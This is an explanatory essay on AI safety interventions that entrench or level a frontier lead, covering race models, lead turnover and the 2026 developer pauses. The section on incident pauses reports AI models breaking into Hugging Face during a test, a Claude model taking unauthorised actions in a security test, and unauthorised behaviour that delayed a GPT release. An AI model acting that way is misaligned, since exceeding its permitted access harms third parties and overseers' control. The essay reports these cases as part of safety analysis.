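# Leader-neutral and leader-entrenching AI safety interventions

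## What the distinction sorts, and why the eventual leader is unknown

AI safety interventions are measures that researchers, companies and governments take to make advanced AI less likely to do serious harm. Some help whoever has the best AI, while others also help one side stay ahead.

Suppose a research group publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, such as a statistical test on a model's internal activity that flags answers that differ from what the model internally represents as true. Any developer can run the test, so it does about as much good whether the strongest model belongs to OpenAI, Google or a company in Hangzhou. People also defend export controls that keep advanced chips from a rival country, such as those the United States has applied to China since 2022, partly on safety grounds. But these controls work by holding one side back, so their value depends on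 whether the other side is the right one to lead.

The *leader* is the company or state with the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a *laggard* is a competitor behind it. The *lead* is the gap between the leader and the nearest laggard, measured in months or in capability. The *eventual leader* is whoever is ahead when it matters most. That might be when AI systems can do most AI research themselves, or it might be later; people disagree. A *leader-neutral* measure has about the same benefit whoever leads, and does not change who leads. A *leader-entrenching* measure makes the present leader more likely to stay ahead. These two labels don't come from a founding paper, but people have argued over the same difference for years in other words.

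### Two questions that the labels run together

We can ask whether a measure's benefit depends on who leads, and whether the measure changes who leads. The answer to both questions is no for the deception test and yes for the chip rule, if the possible leaders are the United States and China. For some other measures the two answers differ, so a single label isn't enough to describe them.

Securing model weights has both leader-neutral and leader-entrenching effects. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone who copies them has the model. Security measures work for any developer, so their benefit does not depend much on which one leads. But theft is a cheap way for a trailing developer to catch up, so a leader that prevents it keeps its lead for longer.

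An intervention can also leave the ranking of companies almost unchanged and still depend on which company leads. For example, an outside evaluator with a desk at one company and full access to its models does little good if a different company develops dangerous systems first. This arrangement is a bet on one leader, neither neutral nor entrenching. It is easy to mistake for neutral work because it holds nobody back.

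Other measures, called *levelling* measures, narrow the lead. The standard example is an open-weight release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model's weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones (models whose developers keep the weights to themselves) by four months on average. So a laggard more than four months behind can download a better model than it can build. The leader has little control over this, because several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which themselves trail the leader.

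Levelling changes the competitors' positions relative to one another, as entrenchment does, so it is not neutral. Someone who thinks a close race makes developers careless will count it as a harm.

### Between companies or between states

Whether an intervention is leader-neutral or leader-entrenching also depends on which competitors are being compared. American export controls let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy the same chips under the same rules, so they favour none of the three, and any safety they provide does not depend on which of the three is ahead. The controls are therefore neutral between American companies, but they openly entrench the United States' lead over China.

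Even this last label depends on who is ahead today. If Chinese developers had the best models and American firms still controlled the supply of chips, the same rule would be a levelling measure.

Licensing, which requires official approval of a developer or model before training or release, plausibly works in the opposite direction. The cost of an application weighs more on a small company than on a large one, so licensing should protect companies that are already big. But if the leading state is the only one to adopt it, that state's developers slow down while foreign ones carry on, and its lead over other states shrinks. Whether licensing is entrenching therefore depends on whether the leader in question is a company or a state.

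The table scores six measures on both questions at both levels. The scores are guesses based on how each measure should work in theory, and the evidence may prove any of them wrong.

| Measure | Does the benefit depend on which company leads? | Does it change which company leads? | Does the benefit depend on which state leads? | Does it change which state leads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, published | No | No | No | No |
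| Verification | No | No | No, if every leading state admits inspectors | Not by itself |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Partly: a national scheme covers home developers | No |
| Weight security | Little, if all front-runners adopt it | Entrenches slightly | Partly: a laggard's weights matter less | Entrenches |
| Chip export controls | No, among home companies | No, among home companies | Yes | Entrenches |
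| Licensing | No, among companies it binds | Entrenches | Yes: it binds home developers only | Levels, if the leading state acts alone |

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. It gets a "no" in every column of the table only if it is published and other developers can afford to use it. A company that keeps a good method to itself has an advantage over other developers. If the method also makes its models more useful to customers, the company gains a commercial advantage too, which could widen the lead.

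Verification covers the technical and institutional means of checking that a developer or state keeps to a rule or agreement. An inspection does not change anyone's rank, but the agreement it checks can affect the ranking. For example, a cap on the size of training runs might hold everyone roughly where they stood when they signed, which favors whoever was ahead. The last cell in the row is hedged for this reason.

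In incident reporting, developers tell an authority or one another about failures and near misses. Only the entry about states is doubtful here, because lessons from one country's reporting scheme don't help a leader in another country unless the authority passes them on.

### Why people who care about safety disagree about entrenchment

Entrenchment isn't necessarily bad. One argument for it is that a longer lead gives a developer more time for safety work. A developer whose nearest rival is two years behind can spend six months testing a model and still release first, whereas one whose rival is six weeks behind can't. Formal models of AI races are attempts to make this intuition precise. At the extreme, Hadshar grants in *Extreme power concentration*, a developer with no rivals would have no competitive reason to skimp on safety. Having few developers at the front also means there are fewer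 places where a catastrophic mistake could happen and fewer parties to bring into an agreement.

All of that supposes that the leader spends its margin on caution, when it could also spend it on getting further ahead.

The argument against entrenchment is that the same margin also gives the leader power. A lead large enough for safety is probably large enough to abuse, whether against competitors, other countries or the leader's own public. The leader may also be the wrong one to hold that power. Being ahead in AI is good evidence of money, talent and speed, but only weak evidence of care, so someone who entrenches today's leader is choosing on the first three. Such a mistake could be very hard to undo because, as Hadshar argues, people with concentrated power tend to use it to keep it.

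The debate over whether it is more dangerous for many actors or for few to control a technology is older than the terms "leader-neutral" and "leader-entrenching". In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* proposed differential technological development. Bostrom argued that people can rarely stop a technology for good, so they should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the ones that protect against them. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers. The principle sorts technologies by their effect on risk, and ownership matters only in the nanotechnology example, where the worry is about too many owners.

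Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, worried about too few people controlling powerful technology. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) set out defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which asks people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as cleaner indoor air against pandemics or more secure software. Buterin also let the "d" stand for "decentralised" and "democratic", because he preferred protections that work without a trusted central authority. A published test for deception in AI models easily meets that standard, but a plan to make AI safe by keeping one company or government in front is much harder to reconcile with it, even if the plan lowers the risk of an accident.

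All six measures in the table would satisfy Bostrom's principle, provided they reduce risk. They differ in whose position they improve, which is closer to Buterin's concern.

### How long a lead lasts

Someone could accept the argument about time and still not know whom to back. Between companies, the recent record gives little help.

The best public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. For each model that set a new record on release, *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports how many days passed before another model beat it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, led for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 leading models through June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The longest since GPT-4 was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

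The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times. That count is right for models but too high for companies, because a company often overtakes itself. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI held the record from mid-April to mid-November 2025 with four successive models (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro), until Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it.

According to a later tally by Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, the record had passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4 when the top score stood at 174 (GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, scored 161). That is one change every three or four months over about three and a half years, which is slower than the seven-week figure suggests but still very fast compared with legislation. A licensing law that takes two years to pass will entrench whoever is ahead by then, and its drafters can't know who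 that will be.

The situation was similar in autumn 2026, when three companies were close enough that the choice of test could decide which of them was the leader. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), soon after Google's Gemini 4 models had set the standard. The scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* put Fable 5.2 first on a test of long coding tasks, with 69.9% against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon was still first on a test of business workflows, with Fable 5.2 close behind. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came second on Artificial Analysis's separate index (2026).

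The leads are also small, sometimes too small to measure reliably. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI by a single point, Anthropic's first time on top in more than a year. In the table that Epoch AI published afterwards, GPT-5.5 Pro is back in front, by 161.3 to 161.0. Neither model had changed in a way that would explain the reversal, but Epoch refits the index as it adds benchmarks, which shifts scores slightly. The uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That is about two points in seven weeks, the typical time at the top, and much less than the width of that interval. Epoch says that several periods at the top would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. The index also dates each model by its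 release, and a company may be further ahead or behind with systems it has not released.

The lead has passed between companies a dozen times, but it has stayed in the United States. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That analysis uses models up to December 2025, but the newer scores fit it. Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026, scores 153.2, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released six months earlier.

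This makes entrenching a state a different bet from entrenching a company. A government that tightens chip controls knows which state it is helping, at least for the next few years, so people can argue about whether that state should lead. When a regulator's rules favour incumbents, nobody can yet tell which company they will help to lead. It will quite likely be one of three or four, but these differ in how they are governed and how much risk they accept.

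Past turnover may be a poor guide to the period that matters most. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a small advantage could compound, and the company ahead at that point might never lose its lead. Turnover would then stop, but judging by the record so far, the lead would be only a few weeks long when the compounding began, and any of several companies could hold it.

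## Race models and a laboratory test of them

The case for entrenchment depends on the assumption that a leader with time to spare will use it for safety. Game theorists have built models of AI races to work out when a leader would do that. The models leave out almost everything about real companies, but anyone who builds one has to specify exactly what a lead is worth and how the laggard can respond. Most of the differences between the models' results come from those two choices.

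### How a lead pays for safety

Later race models usually start from the one in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In that model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

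The winner's safety level is also its probability of success, so a winner at 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a working AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team then wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and picks safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity. So overtaking pays when

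s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its level of caution to Δ/e. Above that level, the runner-up would gain by rushing past it. When the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Capability and safety are measured in the same units here, so a team that goes from no precautions to complete ones uses up a lead of exactly 1. The table gives worked examples for a small lead and a large one.

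| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Doubling the lead entrenches the leader, while lowering enmity makes the race safer whoever is in front. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Merging also reduces the number of teams, which makes the race safer in most versions of the model.

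The result depends on the assumption that a lead is useful only for winning. Once a team in the model is sure of coming first, more capability brings it no more profit or power, so it uses the whole surplus for precautions. People who favour entrenchment hope a real leader would do the same, but the model can't be evidence that one would, because Armstrong and colleagues built that behaviour into it.

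Their most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any capability, including its own. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster in that case. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether the race is close, so they all settle on one safety level that suits the average race, whereas a leader that sees a rival just behind has to drop its precautions to stay in front. With low enmity, ignorance is still safest, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

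In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues reasonably treated real developers as nearly ignorant, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 can read one another's scores within days of a release, so they are much closer to the case where everybody knows everything. Their leads are also short, though nobody knows how to convert a lead of seven weeks into the model's units.

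### Leaders who keep racing

Later models change what the leader can do with its lead. In some of them it no longer slows down.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a lead that comes from cheap computing power, so theirs is the closest of these models to representing a chip policy. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If any developer causes a disaster, all of them are harmed.

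They then lower the price of computing for one developer and hold the other's price fixed. If better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe, the chance of a safe outcome falls at first, because the favoured developer spends part of its savings on performance while its rival is still close enough to compete. But as the price approaches zero, the rival effectively stops competing, the favoured developer can be both first and careful, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches certainty. So slightly increasing a small lead can make a safe outcome less likely, even though a very large lead would make it more likely.

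The depth of the dip depends on the safety tax, the performance that a developer gives up to be safer. The dip can disappear when the tax is low. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a case with hardly any tax, because customers won't buy a fast car that crashes. When the tax is high, they find that helping the more productive developer is often better than helping the less productive one, because closing the gap between them makes both cut corners on safety. This is probably the best argument for entrenchment in these models.

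They also test a common argument for backing a particular company, that it takes safety more seriously than its rivals. In their model, a safety-conscious developer is one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising such a developer typically helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often lowers safety if it is only somewhat more so. Someone who wants to favour the most careful company therefore needs to know how much more careful it is than its rivals, which outsiders can rarely measure.

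A subsidy to the leader is only loosely parallel to a chip export control. Both widen the gap in what each side can afford, but the subsidy lowers the leader's price while the control raises the laggard's.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that a lead is useful only for winning, and model a race with no finish line. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero to some maximum, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow with the size of the gap. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

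If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither firm gains by changing only its own), and the firms can move no faster than safety research, which the paper calls pacing. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard always runs at full speed. If the leader slows down at all, it gives up its lead by waiting until the laggard has drawn level, and the two then move forward together with the safety line. When safety research is too far behind, waiting is not worthwhile for the leader, so it races on instead.

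Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in the middle range, with a leader that starts exactly on the safety line and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival would keep racing even after catching up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its starting profit, and continuing to race is worth 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5%, but the leader races because slowing down would give up its lead for just a brief period of safety.

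This nearly reverses the result of Armstrong and colleagues. When a lead earns money every day, a leader with a wider lead has more to lose by waiting and must wait longer. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this gives a laggard a reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slow one. AI companies sell what they build long before any finish line, so I expect a model with ongoing earnings to describe them better than one with a single prize.

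Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the last step of a race, when two developers could each release a system that might ruin them both. Releasing it costs the developer a fixed sum. The developer that releases a working system takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system fails, both suffer the same damage, whichever of them released it.

A developer in this position compares releasing the system with letting its rival do so. The expected damage is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose release costs 1 and the system has an even chance of working. The developer then gains by going first if the prize is worth more than 2, however bad a failure would be. If it compared release with nobody releasing anything, it would need a prize of at least 12 when a failure does 10 in damage, and at least 102 when a failure does 100. The range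 between the two thresholds therefore widens as the damage grows. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" because a developer there releases the system even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had.

The damage cancels only because Tan assumes a tie, in which the rival will release an equally risky system at the same moment if the first developer holds back. A developer with a real lead can hold back for a while without anyone taking its place, so the damage no longer cancels.

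Tan also considers a case directly relevant to entrenchment, in which a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's. In an example with the numbers above and a failure cost of 10, the developer thinks its rival's system has only a 40% chance of working. It expects to prevent damage worth 1 by going first, which covers the cost of release, so it would release its system for any prize, however small. In this case, concern about disaster speeds the developer up. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though they can't all be right about being the safest.

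### Trading a lead, and watching the rival

A leader can also share some of its technology with a laggard in return for the laggard leaving the race. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2022 model of this exchange by Stafford and Trager, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the model, the leader gains from the exchange if the two sides are not too close in capability. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning, so it would presumably ask for more technology than the leader wants to share.

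Such a deal narrows the gap in capability but also settles who leads, so it is both levelling and entrenching. It works only if the laggard actually leaves the race, and a leader that can't check this risks handing technology to a competitor.

Sharing the prize avoids having to decide who should lead. In Tan's model, the pressure to release first weakens as the loser's guaranteed share grows, and it disappears at an equal split. With a release cost of 1, an even chance of failure and damage of 10, a loser's share of about 45% is enough to delay release until the two sides together would gain from it. Developers could promise to share before anyone knows who will win, and the promise would bind whoever did. This makes sharing one of the few leader-neutral measures in this literature. Anything that stops the loser from copying the winner's model, such as better weight security, reduces the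 loser's share.

Restraint also depends on how soon each side finds out that the other has broken it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a capability and when it deploys it, and the rival can see the capability only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly goes back to full speed builds up a lead during the delay. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay gives that firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond.

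With the profit, discount and safety rates from their example of a leader that slows down, and a constant risk in the middle range (0.75 in their units), their formulas make pacing worth 0.40 to each firm. Breaking away is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and 0.44 if it never notices, so the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay before the rival notices is short. The delay decides the outcome only in this middle range. At low risk the firms won't hold back even if each can see everything the other does, and at high risk they can hold back however long the delay.

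Fudenberg and Koh take this as a reason to let outside evaluators watch a company's internal models. Having evaluators at only one company is not enough, because the other could still break away unseen.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raised the risk, but the models differ in two ways. First, Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once and can't react to one another, so a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners and no way to agree on anything. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and each can punish the other for speeding up. Second, Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how capable a rival is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has kept its pace. A public leaderboard mostly provides the first kind of information and an inspection can provide the second, so Armstrong and colleagues'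 result is a weak argument against verification.

### An experiment with 338 players

All of these results follow from assumptions about how rational players would act. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed people's actual behaviour. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, where each played a company competing with the other to develop a technology.

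In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points per round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further along at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

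Unsafe moves carried a risk of losing everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The risk applied only to players who won or tied, and it did not affect their rivals.

The prize was much bigger than what players could earn along the way, and a lead of half a step was enough to win it. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the 100-point prize at a 10% risk, even in the group with the highest maximum risk. So it is not surprising that players often chose Unsafe in all three groups.

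Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But the 60% and 90% groups played almost identically (p = 1 after correction), and appetite for risk did not predict Unsafe play.

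The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results had departed from their original model. That group played Unsafe more than the other two. One caption in the paper reverses this, but the signs of the tests and of the regression estimates both support it. The result makes sense because, over nine rounds at 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 61 points, compared with 59 each for two who always choose Safe.

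The findings about leads come from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. The analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people, from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was imitation. When the race was roughly level and a player had just played Safe, the player's odds of playing Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. This held in all the regressions of the main analysis, but in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

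The evidence that being ahead makes people less likely to play Unsafe is much weaker. In one regression that controls for each player's first move, each step ahead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without that control, the effect is smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Even the significant estimate applies only when both players had just played Safe. After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no reduction in Unsafe play from being ahead.

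Measuring leads this way has a deeper problem, because nobody in the experiment was given a head start. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, half a step at a time, so the players in front were largely the ones who liked playing Unsafe. That could hide a calming effect as easily as create a false one. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the estimates as causal, although their paper's title suggests that reading. An experiment that randomly gave some players a head start would answer the question much better.

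They also built a simulation in which players follow one of four simple rules, two of which copy the rival's last move. The simulation reproduces the differences between the groups. But the best-fitting version has a lot of random behaviour and only a weak tendency towards strategies with higher payoffs, so the fit adds little.

The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, while the disasters in the race models hit everyone. People might take more care if a gamble could ruin somebody else, or they might reason like Tan's developers and ignore a danger that they can't escape by waiting. The experiment can't show which. Its participants were members of the public, playing for small stakes over about ten rounds, with no colleagues, regulators or customers to answer to. The results are reasonable evidence that people match a rival's risky move when they lose little by doing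 so, but barely any evidence about developers with a lead.

### Calm leaders and provoked laggards

We therefore need models to work out how a wider lead affects the two sides together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful model for this purpose, because the leader and the laggard can react differently in it. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

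Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% figure from surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing is more like going ahead slowly with every precaution. Racing adds 0.15 to the capability used to determine which state wins.

The table applies their formulas to what they call informed enemies. Losing to the rival is worth nothing to either side, and the more capable side usually wins. The table sets the harm of a catastrophe at twice the benefit of a safe win.

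| Leader's advantage | Leader | Laggard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pauses if it trusts the other side, otherwise races | The same | 0% or 15% |
| 0.05 | Races | Races | 15% |
| 0.30 | Pauses | Races | 2.7% |

When the two sides are level, a mutual pause can last if they trust each other, but it can't once one side has a small advantage. The laggard then has less to gain from a careful race and more from a reckless one, so it races whatever the leader does, and the leader races too because it could still lose. Once the leader's advantage passes about 0.17, the leader is safe enough to pause on its own while the laggard keeps racing, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. At an advantage of 0.30, racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%, and the 2.7% in the table is 15% of that 18%.

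So widening a lead provokes the laggard almost at once, but calms the leader only once the lead is larger. Jensen and colleagues found a similar pattern with subsidies, where a small subsidy reduced safety and a very large one increased it. If a catastrophe is bad enough (about four times as bad as a safe win is good, at an advantage of 0.30), the laggard pauses as well.

The low risk in the last row depends on the assumption that a laggard can cause a disaster only if it wins. Jensen and colleagues assume in their main case that any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses. A racing laggard would then bring a 15% risk however far ahead the leader was, and the leader could not reduce that risk by staying calm.

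Tan expects the laggard to become dangerous near the end of the race, even if the leader has been careful until then. If reliable monitoring shows that the laggard is far behind, the leader can take the time to test properly. But the same monitoring also shows the laggard when it is about to lose, and it may then release an unsafe system while it still can. Tan argues this in words and does not derive it from the equations, which have no leader or laggard until somebody deploys. The argument is still plausible, particularly for races between states that see defeat as a threat to their survival.

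In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader begins to pause when its lead slightly exceeds what the laggard gains by cutting corners. Nobody has measured that gain for real developers. If skipping safety work saved about two months, the typical seven-week lead between companies would be too short for the leader to pause, and entrenching a company slightly would make matters worse. The seven-month American lead over China would be long enough for a leader that cared only about winning to pause. But if the leader also earns money from every month it stays ahead, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, even that lead might not slow it down.

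## What developers at the front have done with a lead

The race models differ on whether a leader will use its lead to be careful. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, both near the front, held back training or releases and gave safety as the reason.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | About four months | Unfinished safeguards against hacking |
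| August | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks | Its models broke into another company |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents during tests |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Two months at most, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment, with no incident |
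| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Public release of new frontier models | No fixed date | Weak filters against misuse |

Nearly all the details come from the companies themselves.

### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos model is the best evidence that a leader will give up a large lead for safety. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner who had accused the company of only wanting to win the race to superintelligence. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. One was to hold Mythos back for four months, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Anthropic had trained a model of this level by February but gave access only to a few partners, for work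 on defending against hackers, until its safeguards were ready in June.

Amodei put the loss at "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A rough calculation fits his account. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, it was within about a point of its best rival on Epoch AI's index, where the top score rises by four to five points every four months. If Anthropic already had a model as good as Fable 5 in February, it was then about four months ahead of anything its rivals had released, and by June it had almost no lead left. However, the scores have wide error margins, and rivals may have been holding back models too.

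A developer that holds back a release gives up less than it seems to, though, because it can still use the model to speed up its own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the difference to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

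### Pauses after incidents

The summer pauses affected training itself. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents at Anthropic had come to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

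Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features and that the reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning. This was a real sacrifice and is hard to dismiss as publicity.

But these pauses are weak evidence that a lead makes a company careful. If a lead had caused them, only the company in front should have paused, but both did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard never slows down. The incidents explain the timing much better than a lead does. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to reassure investors.

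Being near the front may still have made it easier to pause. Two weeks is less than a third of the seven weeks a model typically spends at the top, so neither company risked much. To separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the incident, we would need to see how a company far behind responds to a similar incident.

OpenAI probably lost more by halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI #196*. OpenAI therefore went without a new flagship for at most two months, though a delay of that length can decide which developer is first.

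### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

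Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous uses of a model. It had also limited its own staff's use of one new model during further testing. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei calling these delays "costly". Limiting internal use affects the race more than delaying a release does, because it slows the research that leads to the next model.

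Anthropic used part of the delay to protect its lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security issues and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters make it harder for anyone, including a trailing developer, to steal model weights and the methods behind them.

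Critics doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. Hot Air, a commentary site hostile to Amodei, quoted a post accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training starts. Anthropic also kept selling new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

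The charge that Anthropic made up the explanation after missing a date is probably wrong. Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already listed a decision to delay pretraining by more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble. But the prospectus doesn't show whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

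The share price is also inconclusive. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They closed almost 16% up. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that same day, so some funds had to buy the stock whatever they thought of the delay.

This is one apparently genuine voluntary delay by a company that was first on some tests and second on others. It shows that a company can slow down without a comfortable lead, but not whether a bigger lead would have produced a longer delay.

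### A promise that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's written policy ties delaying development to having a lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company decides what safeguards its models need, used to include a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, whatever rivals did. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, promises a delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay would cover both development and deployment, and would last until Anthropic could make that case or no longer had the lead.

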